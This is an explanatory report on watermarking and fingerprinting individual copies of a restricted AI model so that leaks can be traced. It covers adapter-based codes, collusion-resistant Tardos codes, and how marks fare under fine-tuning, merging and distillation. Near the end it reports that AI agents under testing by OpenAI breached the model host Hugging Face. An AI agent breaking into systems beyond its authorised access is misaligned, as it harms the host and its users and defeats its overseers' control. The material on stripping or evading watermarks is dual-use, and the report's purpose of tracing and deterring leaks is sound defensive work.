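KinGuard needs only text, so it would work on more services than EverTracer. It is also harder to detect than the two question-and-answer methods. An attack that tries to make a model produce a fixed response detected every mark of one of those methods and half the marks of the other, but none of KinGuard's.

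Average accuracy on 12 benchmarks rose slightly after marking, for example from 55.9% to 58.8% for Llama 2. The researchers attribute this to training that resembles how models normally learn. But stories about two invented families are unlikely to have improved a model's logic and science, so it is safer to conclude only that the mark did no visible harm.

KinGuard's experiments also tested only ownership. To trace leaks, an issuer could train each laboratory's copy on stories about a different invented family, then test a leaked copy on each family. The stories would have to be quite different, because if they all followed one template, a copy trained on one laboratory's family might also do well on another's.

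### Intrinsic fingerprints

Researchers can also recognise a model without inserting anything, by using its natural characteristics, which are called intrinsic fingerprints. They can compare its weights with those of a known model, compare the internal signals that the two produce for the same input, or search for unusual prompts that make one particular model respond distinctively. Unlike the marks described so far, intrinsic fingerprints do not reduce the model's quality.

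Intrinsic fingerprints identify which model a file comes from, but they cannot distinguish identical copies. They don't help much even if the copies carry different watermarks, because a useful fingerprint must still match a model after fine-tuning. It therefore has to be insensitive to small changes in the weights, including recipient watermarks.

They could still save work at the start of an investigation. If a suspect file has nothing in common with the hacking model, investigators have no reason to look for a laboratory's code in it.

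### One set of adapters for every recipient

The methods above need a training run for every copy. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) presents a scheme called PPMoE that avoids this. PPMoE was designed for companies that license one model to many customers, a situation very close to that of the 200 laboratories.

PPMoE works only on mixture-of-experts models, which are now common among the largest language models. Many layers of such a model contain dozens of small networks, called experts. For each word or piece of a word, a component called the router picks a few experts to use. OLMoE, the smallest model in the tests, has 64 experts in each layer and uses eight at a time.

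**Threat model.** Liu and colleagues assume that the adversary has a complete copy of the model and can change it in any way. In some of their tests, the adversary also knows how the scheme works. The adversary does not know the secret triggers and lacks the resources to train an equivalent model or distill this one on a large scale. The unmarked original must also stay secret, because someone who had it could subtract it from a marked copy to find the changes, or leak the original itself. PPMoE would therefore be a poor choice for a slightly modified version of a public model. All five models in the experiments were public, so the tests only simulate a secret original.

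The default code has 16 positions, each holding one of four symbols. Each position has its own trigger, a nonsense word or odd string of punctuation that the owner puts at the start of a prompt. Each symbol corresponds to a rarely used expert in one of the model's middle layers. If the fifth position holds the symbol 2, the fifth trigger should make the router pick the expert for 2 and none of the experts for the other three symbols.

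Liu and colleagues train 64 small adapters, one for each symbol at each position. The adapters change the attention layers, where the model combines information from different parts of the prompt before it reaches the router. The router and the experts stay unchanged. The researchers train each adapter to respond only to its own trigger and to have no effect on ordinary prompts.

Adapters that work on their own can interfere with each other when combined. Liu and colleagues therefore trained all 16 adapters of a random code together in every second training step. Without this joint training, they could read the complete code from only 25 of 50 copies.

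To make a copy, the owner picks the 16 adapters that represent the recipient's code and adds their values to the original weights. Training all 64 adapters on a single data-centre graphics card took 1.3 hours for OLMoE and 2.1 hours for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 15.7 billion weights. Each copy then took 0.6 seconds to make for OLMoE and 3.2 seconds for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on a desktop computer, so an issuer could make 200 copies of the larger model in under 11 minutes.

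**Detection.** Investigators who have the file can read the code in two ways. They can run prompts that contain each trigger and see which experts the router picks more often than in the original model. Or they can subtract the original weights from the suspect copy's and calculate which adapters best explain the difference. On unaltered copies, this calculation gave more than 0.9998 for an adapter the owner had added and 0.0001 for one the owner had not.

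If investigators can only query a suspected copy, they build candidate copies with different codes and check which one best predicts its answers. Trying every possible code would take far too long, so they start with the most likely symbol at each position and revise one position at a time until no change improves the prediction. They accept a symbol only if the candidate predicts the answers better than the unmarked original does.

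With access to the weights, Liu and colleagues read every position of the mark correctly in 50 copies of each of the five models. They also identified the right recipient every time from a register of 10,000. In two models, the mark stayed readable when the prompt began with general instructions that were not in the adapters' training data, such as those a licensee's software might add.

Reading a copy's code from only the text of its answers took 128 queries. This method read 98.8% of the positions correctly in the worst of 15 settings, and recovered 234 of 240 complete codes across all settings. The published percentages imply six misread positions, so each of the six failed codes had a single wrong symbol. If the registered codes differed from one another in enough positions, the nearest one would still be the correct match. Using probabilities recovered 239 of the 240 codes. No unmarked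 model produced a false match.

A watermark with 16 positions, each holding one of four symbols, allows 4^16 codes, or about 4.3 billion. The supply of rarely used experts limits the number of positions. In OLMoE, the scheme excludes the 16 busiest experts in a layer, which leaves 48 experts. Each position needs four experts, so one layer has room for 12 positions and four layers for 48 positions. Liu and colleagues tested codes of up to 32 positions.

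The method for drawing the codes helps to identify recipients who pool their copies, but it also makes the codes more alike. On average, two recipients' codes match in about half their positions. Among the 19,900 possible pairs of 200 recipients, about five should differ in only one position. One misread symbol could then trace a leaked copy to the wrong laboratory. An issuer should check for such pairs and draw new codes, or use more positions.

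**Effect on performance.** Liu and colleagues describe the loss of performance as negligible. It was small on average, with marked copies keeping 96.9% of the original models' accuracy on mathematics, programming, factual questions and reading comprehension. But one model fell from 55.8% to 49.9% on short programming tasks, and another from 45.7% to 38.3% on reading comprehension. A third improved from 63.8% to 67.3% on reading comprehension, so some of the variation is probably chance, especially with only three marked copies of each model.

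Programming is the skill that matters most for the hacking model, and four of the five models tested got worse at it when watermarked. The issuer should therefore repeat its 100 simulated intrusions on several marked copies before sending any out. It should also be cautious about applying these results to larger models, since the largest one tested had about 30 billion weights. All the results come from the scheme's developers, which is another reason for caution.

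### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed to detect it | Bits carried | Cost per copy | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in the weights (Uchida and colleagues) | The file | 256 in the main test | One fine-tuning run | 7.70% errors, against 7.66% unmarked |
| Secret questions | Text answers | Presence or absence as tested; one bit per question if each has two possible answers | One fine-tuning run | Small |
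| Memorised texts (EverTracer) | Word probabilities | Presence or absence | 10 or 20 passes over 100 texts | From almost none to noticeable, depending on the texts |
| Invented families (KinGuard) | Text answers | Presence or absence | 300 passes over about 300 narratives | No loss in average accuracy |
| Combined adapters (PPMoE) | The file, or text answers with less certainty | 32 by default, up to 64 in tests | Seconds, after one or two hours of shared training | 3.1% of accuracy lost on average, more on some tasks |
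| Intrinsic fingerprint | The file or answers, depending on the method | None that identify a recipient | None | None |

PPMoE has the strongest published results for marking 200 laboratories' copies of a mixture-of-experts model, before anyone tampers with the copies. It is also the only method in the table whose developers tested it on a register of recipients. If the hacking model were not a mixture-of-experts model, the issuer would have to pay for 200 fine-tuning runs and choose between a code in the weights, which holds far more information, and a mark that investigators can read from the model's answers alone.

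### Code, datasets and other components

Adapters are made of weights, so an issuer can mark them in much the same way as full models, though they have fewer weights in which to hide a code. Datasets and program code need other techniques.

*Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) recommends that sellers of training data hide a different message in each buyer's copy, so that they can identify the source of a leak. In a collection of documents, the issuer could do this by choosing between equivalent wordings. Twenty places with two options each give about a million versions. Marks in training text can carry over to a model trained on it, so they might also show whose copy was used to train an unauthorised model.

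Tables of measurements are harder to mark without damaging them. An issuer could change the last digit of some values or add a few invented records, but either might lead a researcher to a wrong conclusion. Reordering the rows is harmless, but a recipient can easily remove that mark by sorting the table. If the issuer alters values, it should tell recipients how large the changes could be without revealing where they are.

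In program code, the issuer can vary the names of internal variables, the order of functions that don't depend on each other, or the way a calculation is written, all without changing what the program does. But automatic formatting removes differences in layout, and compiling the code usually removes the names. Two recipients could also find most of the differences in minutes with an ordinary file-comparison program.

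Some components are too small to hide a watermark in. A 20-line script or a single genetic sequence may have no part that the issuer can change without affecting what the component does. For these, the issuer has to give copies to very few people, or to no one.

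## Does the watermark survive changes to the model or the pooling of copies?

Investigators can usually tell 200 unaltered marked copies apart. But a laboratory may have quantised or fine-tuned its copy before the leak, and the leaker may have combined it with a second laboratory's copy. In published tests, quantisation and pruning usually do little damage to a watermark, but merging and long fine-tuning can make it unreadable. Combined copies are harder to deal with because the issuer has to plan for them before sending out any copies.

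### Why some changes do more damage

In the method of Uchida and colleagues, each bit of the code depends on whether a sum of weights, each multiplied by a secret number, is positive or negative. Suppose there are 1,152 weights and every secret number is 1 or −1. To set a bit to 1, training could move each weight by just 0.001 in the direction that raises the sum, which adds about 1.15 to it.

Quantisation then rounds every weight. Even if the rounding errors are around 0.003 each, three times the size of the original shifts, they mostly cancel because some go up and others go down, and their total is typically about 0.1. Pruning half the weights removes about half the added signal, and averaging the model with an unmarked version halves every shift. Either change leaves about 0.58, which may still be enough to read the bit correctly but gives less protection against further damage.

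Fine-tuning is less predictable because its changes aren't random. Training moves the weights in whatever direction fits the new examples, and thousands of small steps can together weaken the mark. Fine-tuning can weaken watermarks in a model's behaviour more directly. If an issuer has trained a model to favour certain words and a user then trains it on ordinary text, every example weakens that preference.

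### Output watermarks in open models

Researchers have measured these effects most systematically for output watermarks that developers train into a model's weights. These marks can't identify a recipient, but the measurements show how long a signal in the weights can last.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, put several such watermarks into Llama 2 7B, a Meta language model with about seven billion weights. They altered the marked models in various ways, generated 100 passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each, and counted how many passages a detector recognised. They set the detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of unmarked passages. The table gives results for two of the watermarks. One trains the model to favour certain words, and the other adds a secret pattern of random noise to one layer's weights.

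| Change to the model | Favoured words | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantised to 4 bits (NF4) | 98% | 97% |
| Half the weights pruned (Wanda) | 100% | 97% |
| Merged equally with the unmarked model | 50% | 68% |
| Merged, with 70% from the unmarked model | 17% | 33% |
| All weights fine-tuned on maths problems, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| All weights fine-tuned on general web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
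| All weights fine-tuned on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Quantisation and pruning did little damage to the watermark because both are designed to change the model's behaviour as little as possible. Casper and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that quantisation, pruning, merging and fine-tuning can all make such watermarks undetectable. The results support this for merging and fine-tuning, but not for quantisation or pruning at the levels tested.

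Newer watermarks differ in how well they survive quantisation, so an issuer can't assume that it is always harmless. *OpenStamp* (2026) also tested Llama 2 7B and found that its watermark remained easy to detect after quantisation. But *MarkTune* (2025) reports that detection fell from 96% to 75% after 8-bit quantisation, to 84% after pruning a fifth of the weights, and to 58% after an equal merge with another model. Its detector allowed 1% false alarms, and a stricter threshold would make these detection rates lower.

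The method of fine-tuning also matters. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained only a small adapter on the maths problems, the detector still recognised 99% of the general-text passages from the model with favoured words, compared with 55% when they trained all the weights. The watermark became much weaker on mathematical text, and *OpenStamp* found a similar pattern after training a model to follow instructions. If a laboratory has fine-tuned the hacking model on security records, investigators may therefore have more success looking for an output watermark in its answers about cooking or history.

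The merging results are probably too pessimistic for certified downloads. Gloaguen and colleagues merged each marked model with its unmarked original, partly because this is a severe test. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026), which presents the first output watermark designed to survive merging, also treats this merge as a good stand-in for the worst case. People more often merge several models that descend from the same marked one. If the issuer kept the unmarked original secret, the 200 laboratories could not reproduce the severe case unless the hacking model was itself a lightly modified public model.

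Longer training can make a watermark last. In a further experiment with GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, Gloaguen and colleagues compared watermark training on 40 million tokens with training on nine billion. They then fine-tuned the models on maths problems for 2,500 steps. The detector recognised 66% of passages from the briefly trained model and 91% from the one trained for longer. It recognised 96% from a model that had learned from watermarked data since the start of its training. The gains were smaller after fine-tuning on general web text, where the figures were 73%, 84% and 79% respectively. An issuer might be able to afford the longer training once, for a watermark that all copies share, but not 200 times.

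### Recipient watermarks after ordinary changes

A recipient watermark differs from copy to copy, so enough of its bits must survive to identify a single laboratory. This requires more information than an output watermark, which needs only enough signal for a detector to determine whether it is present.

Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, tested recipient watermarks in Stable Diffusion 2, a model that generates images from text. They inserted a small module into the model's last stage, which turns a compressed internal representation into a picture. The module's settings depend on the recipient's 48-bit code. Every image that recipient's copy generates contains the code, which a separate network can read. After the initial training, making a copy for another recipient requires only new settings.

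The network read more than 99% of the bits correctly from unaltered copies. In a test with 10,000 registered codes, it traced nearly every image to the right copy. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, it read more than 90% of the bits correctly, or at least 43 of the 48. Fei and colleagues treat 41 matching bits as enough to attribute an image, so the code was still usable but could not withstand much more damage.

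Part of this durability comes from training the watermark to withstand harmful changes. At each training step, Fei and colleagues estimate which small change to the weights would damage the code most, apply it temporarily, measure the damage, and adjust the model so that the code would survive it. Without this procedure, the network read about seven percentage points fewer of the bits after fine-tuning, which would put many copies near or below the 41-bit limit.

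These results may not carry over to language models. Fei and colleagues note that people who customise image generators mainly train an earlier part of the system and leave the final stage alone. But a laboratory that fine-tunes all of a language model's weights will change the ones that hold its watermark.

Codes read directly from the weights can also be durable. Uchida and colleagues reported that theirs was still complete after they pruned 65% of an image classifier's parameters. But a laboratory may well quantise the hacking model, fine-tune it and then merge it with another model. According to Casper and colleagues, the field has no standard benchmark for realistic combinations of such changes. The issuer could run its own tests by making the changes that laboratories say they plan to make to several marked copies, then trying to read the codes. It could also supply the quantised version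 itself, so that it knows the code is readable in the form most laboratories will use.

Someone determined to remove a watermark can go beyond these ordinary changes. Casper and colleagues warn that sophisticated combinations of changes can defeat even the more robust methods.

### Why distillation may leave the watermark behind

Distillation creates a new model with its own weights, often with a different number of layers, so a code in the original weights does not carry over. Secret questions are unlikely to help either, because someone distilling the hacking model would ask it about software flaws, not about what the harbourmaster of Ullen kept in the third drawer. The new model's training data would contain neither the secret answer nor KinGuard's stories about invented families.

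Output watermarks have a better chance of surviving because they are present in ordinary answers, and a model trained on those answers can learn the watermark. Fei and colleagues describe the same effect in image generators trained on watermarked pictures.

Someone who distills a watermarked copy into a new model would, in effect, be fine-tuning the new model on the watermark along with everything else. An issuer could therefore trace recipients by giving each copy a different output watermark, and investigators could check text from a suspect model against all 200. But later training on unmarked text could weaken the signal, as it did in the experiments with Llama 2. Whether the watermark survives might also depend on how closely the new model resembles the old one. *MarkTune* tested distillation from the model's word probabilities, but not into a model of a different design.

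Researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry without a watermark. Casper and colleagues say that most such work neglects distillation between models of different designs, although they mention one recent method that may handle it. That method, like an intrinsic fingerprint, could not show which laboratory's copy the distiller used.

Distillation takes more effort than copying a file. The distiller needs many answers from the original model and the computing power to train on them, and the new model learns well only what the questions cover. PPMoE's threat model leaves out large-scale distillation, which is reasonable if the adversary is a dishonest employee of a six-person laboratory, but not if it is a state.

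### What colluders can and cannot change

Collusion means combining two or more recipients' copies to make the source of the result hard to identify. One party can do this alone. A thief who exploits a flaw in server software that several laboratories use may get several copies, and an applicant who passes vetting under two names gets two. *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) points out the second risk for federated learning. Careful identity checks therefore protect the watermark as well as controlling who can download the component.

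The theory of tracing pooled copies is older than watermarks for AI models. In the 1990s the computer scientists Dan Boneh and James Shaw studied the problem for digital files in general. They relied on the marking assumption, which is that colluders can alter a code only at positions where their copies differ. The reasoning is that colluders find marks by comparing copies, so they can't detect a mark that is the same in all of them.

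Suppose two laboratories have these eight-bit codes:

- Laboratory A: 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0
- Laboratory B: 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0

The codes differ in the second, fourth and sixth positions. Under the marking assumption, the combined copy must still have 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0 in the other five. An innocent laboratory with a random code has a one in 32 chance of matching all five.

Longer codes make guilty laboratories much easier to tell from innocent ones. Two random 256-bit codes agree in about 128 places, and the combined copy keeps all of these bits. In each of the other places, its bit must match one laboratory's code or the other's, so at least one of the two laboratories matches the combined copy in about 192 places or more. An innocent laboratory matches in about 128 and has only around a one in a billion chance of reaching 176. If the marking assumption holds and every bit stays readable, 256 random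 bits are enough to catch at least one of two laboratories that pool their copies.

With three colluders, random codes can fail completely. All three copies agree in about a quarter of the positions. If the combined copy uses the bit found in only one of the three copies at each remaining position, each colluder matches it in about half of all positions, as an innocent laboratory would. Longer codes do not help, because the average match is the same for guilty and innocent laboratories.

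### How Tardos codes accuse someone

In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos published a type of code that solves this problem. For each position, the issuer draws a secret probability and gives each laboratory a 1 with that probability. In some positions nearly every laboratory has a 1, and in others hardly any do. The colluders can see where their own copies differ, but not which bits are rare among all 200 laboratories.

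When a leaked copy appears, investigators give every laboratory a score for each position and add up the scores. Sharing a rare symbol with the leaked copy counts heavily against a laboratory, while sharing a common one counts very little. In the version that Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues use, p is the probability that a laboratory would receive the symbol found in the leaked copy. The scores are:

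- if the laboratory has the same symbol: +√((1 − p)/p)
- if it has a different one: −√(p/(1 − p))

For example, suppose the leaked copy has a 1 in a position where each laboratory had only a 10% chance of receiving a 1. A laboratory with a 1 there scores +3, and a laboratory with a 0 scores about −0.33. If the chance had been 50%, the scores would have been +1 and −1.

An innocent laboratory's score at each position averages zero, because in the example it has a 10% chance of +3 and a 90% chance of −0.33. Its total still drifts by chance, typically by about the square root of the number of positions, or about 100 points after 10,000 positions. The colluders' combined total grows steadily with every position, so at least one colluder's total eventually rises clearly above those of the innocent laboratories. Investigators accuse any laboratory whose total passes a threshold.

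More colluders make this harder because the suspicion score is split among them. If their number doubles, each one's average score per position halves. Doubling the code's length would restore each colluder's average total score but also increase the random drift, so the code has to be four times as long. The required length therefore grows with the square of the number of colluders.

### How long the codes have to be

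Tardos proved that the following number of bits, m, is enough:

m = 100c²⌈ln(1/ε)⌉

Here c is the largest number of colluders the code must handle, ε is the acceptable chance of accusing a given innocent laboratory, ln is the natural logarithm, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If ε is one in a billion, ln(1/ε) is 20.7, which rounds up to 21. For three colluders, the code is 100 × 3² × 21 = 18,900 bits long.

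Škorić, Katzenbeisser and Celik showed in 2008 that about π²c² ln(1/ε) bits, roughly a tenth of the original length, are enough when c is large. The figures for small groups in the last column are only a rough guide, since the proof applies to large groups.

| Colluders | Original length | Later length, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,400 bits | 800 bits |
| 3 | 18,900 bits | 1,800 bits |
| 10 | 210,000 bits | 20,000 bits |

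Accepting a higher risk of false accusation shortens the code only a little. If the issuer allowed a one in a million chance of falsely accusing each innocent laboratory, the original code for three colluders would still need 12,600 bits. Planning for two colluders instead of three would shorten the code more.

These lengths far exceed what most model watermarks have carried in tests. PPMoE uses 32 bits by default and up to 64, Fei and colleagues' image watermark uses 48, and Uchida and colleagues used 256 in their main experiment. Fei and colleagues say that existing model watermarks may have too little capacity for codes of this type.

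Capacity is probably a smaller obstacle when investigators have the model file. An eight-billion-weight model has more than 400,000 weights for each of 18,900 bits, so there may well be room for the code, although a code that long would still have to survive fine-tuning. Marks that investigators read by querying the model have much less capacity. Each bit stored as the answer to a secret question needs its own training examples and at least one query, and teaching a model the answers to 18,900 unusual questions without affecting the rest of its behaviour would be hard.

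### What happens when colluders average weights

Averaging the weights of two copies takes no training data and very little computation, and the averaged model usually works as well as either original. Whether the marking assumption still holds depends on where the code is embedded.

If investigators read each bit of the watermark from a sum of weights, averaging two models also averages their sums. Each bit of the combined copy therefore matches that of at least one colluder's copy, as long as nobody makes further changes. For example, if one laboratory's copy gives 0.6 for a bit and another's gives 0.2, the combined copy gives 0.4, and all three read as 1. If the second copy gives −0.3 instead, the combined copy gives 0.15 and takes the first laboratory's bit.

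The codes in images seem to behave similarly. When Fei and colleagues averaged pairs of copies marked with their own method, before adding any defence, each original code matched the combined copy in about 75% of positions. We would expect this if nearly all the shared bits survived and each laboratory kept half of the bits that differed. With ten colluders the match fell to about 62%, close to what a majority vote at each position would give. These are averages, so they do not prove that the marking assumption held in each case.

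But 48 bits are too few to distinguish colluders from innocent users reliably. A colluder matches in about 36 positions and an innocent user in about 24, but these counts vary enough to overlap. With the threshold set to give one false match in 10,000, Fei and colleagues recognised a colluder's code only 41% to 53% of the time across the six versions they compared. In five of these, the combined model still produced good images, and the sixth included a defence meant to prevent that.

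The marking assumption is least reliable for secret questions with set answers. Suppose one copy has learned to label a secret test image "dog" and another to label it "ship". Averaging their weights does not average their answers, because each answer depends on the weights of many layers in a complicated way. The combined model may answer "frog", which neither original copy would. Investigators then learn nothing from that image, and may raise the score of an innocent user whose assigned label is "frog".

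### Training copies to expose colluders

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues designed BlackCATT so that secret test images would still work after colluders average their copies. It is for federated learning in which a trusted coordinator sends each participant a copy of the model. Every copy learns labels for the same 250 test images, which look like random noise, but each copy learns a different list of labels. The lists follow a Tardos code with one symbol for each of the classifier's categories.

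The coordinator holds all the copies, so it can rehearse collusion during training. For each copy, it picks five others and averages the copy with each of them in turn. It then checks how the averaged model labels the test images, and adjusts the copy so that the averaged model gives labels belonging to one of the two participants. In terms of the loss, with j for the copy in training and m for one of the other five:

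collusion loss = Σ min(error on j's labels, error on m's labels)

Because training uses the smaller error, it does not have to favour either participant. The averaged model only needs to match one of them, as the marking assumption requires.

BlackCATT also adjusts the test images so that even small differences between copies produce different labels. For some model designs, a further step keeps the copies' behaviour similar on 500 ordinary pictures, so that the different watermarks don't make the copies diverge and disrupt the shared training.

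Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tested the system on small photographs, with 20 participants in most experiments. At the end of training, they combined random groups of copies 100 times. When they combined pairs, they identified a colluder every time with both model designs they tested. With groups of five, they succeeded every time with a model that sorted photographs into 100 categories, but missed the colluders in 54% of cases with a model that sorted them into ten. With standard watermark training, they could identify someone who leaked a single copy but failed when participants combined their copies.

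Detection also remained likely after colluders pruned the combined model and fine-tuned it on their own data. This held for up to three colluders when there were ten categories and up to four when there were 100.

The system requires strong evidence before it accuses anyone. After all 250 test images, an innocent participant's total is typically about 16 points from zero, but with 100 categories, matching a single rare label can add more than 30 points. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues use a formula that sets the threshold at about 313 points to keep the chance of accusing a given innocent participant below one in a million. They found no false accusations at that setting. The mathematical guarantee may not strictly apply because they adjust the test images during training, so they also tested a permitted error rate of 10%. At that rate, they wrongly accused a participant in at most 4.2% of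 cases and wrongly matched 8.4% of unrelated models.

In federated learning, participants receive copies throughout training, so they can leak one before its BlackCATT watermark is fully developed. An issuer with 200 laboratories would avoid this weakness by sending out only finished copies. But it would have to train all 200 copies together, and the largest experiment had 60 participants. It would also need a substitute for the list of categories, because a language model writes text instead of choosing a label. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues suggest that generative models might need a private add-on that turns their answers into categories, but they tested only image classifiers.

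### Making combined copies useless

Fei and colleagues try to stop colluders from combining their copies into a working model. They rearrange the weights in each copy so that it behaves exactly as before, but its weights no longer line up with those of any other copy.

Averaging two working copies of a model can produce one that doesn't work. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, which multiplies it by 6 overall. Another copy could use −4 and −1.5, which also gives 6. Averaging the two copies' weights gives −1 and 0.75, so that part of the combined model multiplies its input by −0.75 instead of 6.

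Fei and colleagues apply three such changes to the module that holds the code. They reorder its internal channels, rescale some weights while adjusting others to compensate, and reverse the signs of matching weights. The choices depend on the user's identity, so the issuer can reproduce them later.

FID measures image quality by comparing generated pictures with real ones, and a lower score is better. A single marked copy scored about 24. Without the rearrangement, averaging two copies gave 23.55, so the colluders lost no image quality. With it, the score rose to 79.51 and the pictures were badly distorted. Even a mixture with 10% of its weights from the second copy was severely damaged, and adding more colluders did not improve the result. Three other ways of combining two copies also failed to produce usable images.

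This defence gives colluders a reason not to combine their copies, but it doesn't make a combined copy easier to trace. The codes still matched the combined copy in only about 76% of positions, about the same as without the rearrangement. Each colluder still has a working model, but anyone who leaks it unchanged also leaks an intact code. The protection lasts only as long as the colluders can't work out how their copies correspond, and it doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only one copy.

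### Pooled copies of a language model

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues and Fei and colleagues report no results for either defence on a language model. The rearrangement should be easier to adapt, because language models also contain many groups of weights that an issuer can reorder or rescale without changing the output. The issuer would have to rearrange weights throughout the model. If only one small part were rearranged, colluders might replace that part and repair the damage with fine-tuning, which is much harder when the damage runs through every layer.

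In PPMoE, Liu and colleagues draw the codes in a way that helps to identify recipients who pool their copies, although the codes have only 16 positions, far fewer than Tardos codes usually have. The way PPMoE stores the codes may help more. Each copy consists of the original weights plus 16 small adapters, so an average of two copies should contain both laboratories' adapters. Adapters that both laboratories share would be at full strength and the rest at half strength. If investigators have the averaged file and nobody has altered it further, subtracting the original weights should reveal the symbols of both codes.

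Rearranging the weights would interfere with this subtraction unless the issuer could first undo the rearrangement, which is difficult if the file mixes two different rearrangements. An issuer may therefore have to choose between making combined copies useless and being able to trace them. It can test both options before any laboratory downloads the hacking model, by averaging pairs of its own marked copies, repeating the 100 simulated intrusions and checking whether it can still use the register to identify the right two laboratories.

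## Does a matching watermark prove who leaked the copy?

If a suspect model carries the code for copy 137, it is tempting to conclude that the recipient leaked it. Say the issuer sent copy 137 to the six-person laboratory that protects hospitals. Accusing that laboratory involves three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- The suspect model derives from the issuer's model. Investigators need a test that unrelated models fail.
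- It derives from copy 137 and not from another copy. They need a code that matches one entry in the register far better than chance would allow.
- The laboratory leaked it. They need evidence of how the file got out, which the watermark does not contain.

### Is it the issuer's model?

*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) treats this question as deciding whether a suspect model is pirated or independent. A pirated model is an altered version of the owner's model, while an independent model is one that someone trained from scratch without access to the owner's. The owner prepares adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the owner's model give a particular unusual answer. These inputs should produce the same answers from a pirated model but not from an independent one.

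The result depends on the honesty of whoever chose the inputs, because adversarial examples made for one model often work on others. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that a dishonest accuser can look for inputs that also work on independent models, then present the results as evidence of theft. Registering the inputs in advance doesn't solve the problem, because according to *FIT-Print* (2025), a developer who does so can later claim models that other people trained independently. Even a simple, standard way of making adversarial examples worked against some of them.

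An examiner should therefore try the issuer's test on independent models, preferably ones that do the same job. If they pass too, the test can't distinguish a copy from an independent model. The examiner also needs to know whether the issuer built the hacking model from a public one. If so, a suspect model may resemble it only because both were built from the same public model.

### Is it copy 137?

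If the codes are random, investigators can calculate how often an innocent laboratory would match by chance. Suppose each code has 128 bits and investigators accept a match when at least 102 agree. This allows up to 26 misread bits, about a fifth of the code.

An innocent laboratory's code should agree with the extracted one in about 64 of 128 bits. The Chernoff bound, a standard result in probability, gives an upper limit on the chance that at least 102 agree. The calculation starts the laboratory's score at 1 and multiplies it by 102/26, or about 3.92, for each bit that agrees. A bit that disagrees leaves the score unchanged. Since each bit has an even chance of agreeing, the average multiplier is (3.92 + 1)/2, or about 2.46. The bits are independent, so the average score after all 128 is 2.46^128, or about 1.2 × 10⁵⁰.

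A code with 102 agreeing bits scores 3.92^102, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁰. That is 30 billion times the average. A score that is never negative can reach 30 billion times its average at most once in 30 billion tries, so:

chance of a false match ≤ 2.46^128 / 3.92^102 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹

The multiplier of 3.92 makes this limit as tight as possible. The exact probability is even lower, about 4 × 10⁻¹².

With 1,000 recipients, the chance that at least one innocent recipient matches is at most the sum of their individual chances, which is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 30 million. For the 200 laboratories, it is below one in 100 million.

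A strict threshold also misses real leaks. If fine-tuning has garbled a tenth of the bits, copy 137 will almost always pass. If it has garbled a quarter, copy 137 will reach the threshold of 102 only about one time in eight. Lowering the threshold to 96 would raise this to just over half, but the upper limit on the chance of a false match among 1,000 recipients would rise to about one in 19,000. The issuer should choose the threshold before it has a suspect, because otherwise it could pick whichever number gives the answer it wants.

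### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that each bit of an innocent laboratory's code is a fair coin toss, independent of the laboratory's other bits and of the code in the suspect file. *ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption for Tardos codes, whose bits are biased coin tosses. The paper explains that this assumption holds when neither the file nor the way investigators selected it reveals anything else about the innocent recipient's code.

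The misread bits don't have to be independent of one another. Fine-tuning might destroy a whole block of the code, but that damage is unrelated to the coin tosses the issuer made earlier for a different laboratory. The assumption fails if the issuer's random number generator was faulty, or if someone who knew an innocent laboratory's code helped make the file.

Testing many suspect models raises the risk of error again. If the issuer scans a million public models against 1,000 codes, the upper limit on the chance of at least one false match rises from one in 30 million to about 3%. Trying ten ways of reading each file could raise that limit to about 30%. Investigators therefore have to count every attempt, including those that found nothing.

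The problem is worse with a less demanding test. Karim and colleagues allow a one in 1,000 chance of naming an innocent recipient in each investigation. That may be acceptable in a single dispute, but 10,000 routine scans could produce about ten false accusations. If only one of the 10,000 models was a real leak, about ten of the eleven matches would be wrong. They say that repeated investigations need a separate limit on their total error. To keep the total chance of a false accusation at one in 1,000, each of the 10,000 scans could have only a one in 10 million chance.

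The chance of accusing the wrong recipient can be much higher than the chance of a false match. If the issuer's staff sent the wrong copy once in 10,000 deliveries, that error would be about 3,000 times as likely as a chance match among 1,000 recipients. Once the codes are long enough, checking the register prevents more mistakes than adding bits.

### Did the laboratory leak it?

Any of the hospital laboratory's six staff could have copied the file without the others knowing. Liu and colleagues note in their paper on PPMoE that Mistral, a French AI developer, blamed one leak on an employee of an early-access customer. An intruder could also have stolen the file from an honest laboratory. The watermark would be the same in every case. Pfitzmann and Waidner accept in *Anonymous Fingerprinting* (1997) that a real trial would still have to consider theft, even if the seller had cryptographic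 proof of whose copy it was.

The file may not have come from the laboratory. The issuer had copy 137 before the laboratory did, and so did any company that hosted the download. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot distinguish a server leak from a leak by the recipient of the same copy. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a model host, according to OpenAI's report. The breach is not evidence that anyone took restricted weights, but it shows that an investigator can't assume a host is secure.

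Changes to the leaked model can help locate the source. If the model has learned details from attack records that only the hospital laboratory holds, the file must have leaked after the laboratory fine-tuned it. That makes the issuer and the host unlikely sources, though it doesn't distinguish a dishonest employee from a thief. If the file is identical to the issued copy, any of them could have leaked it.

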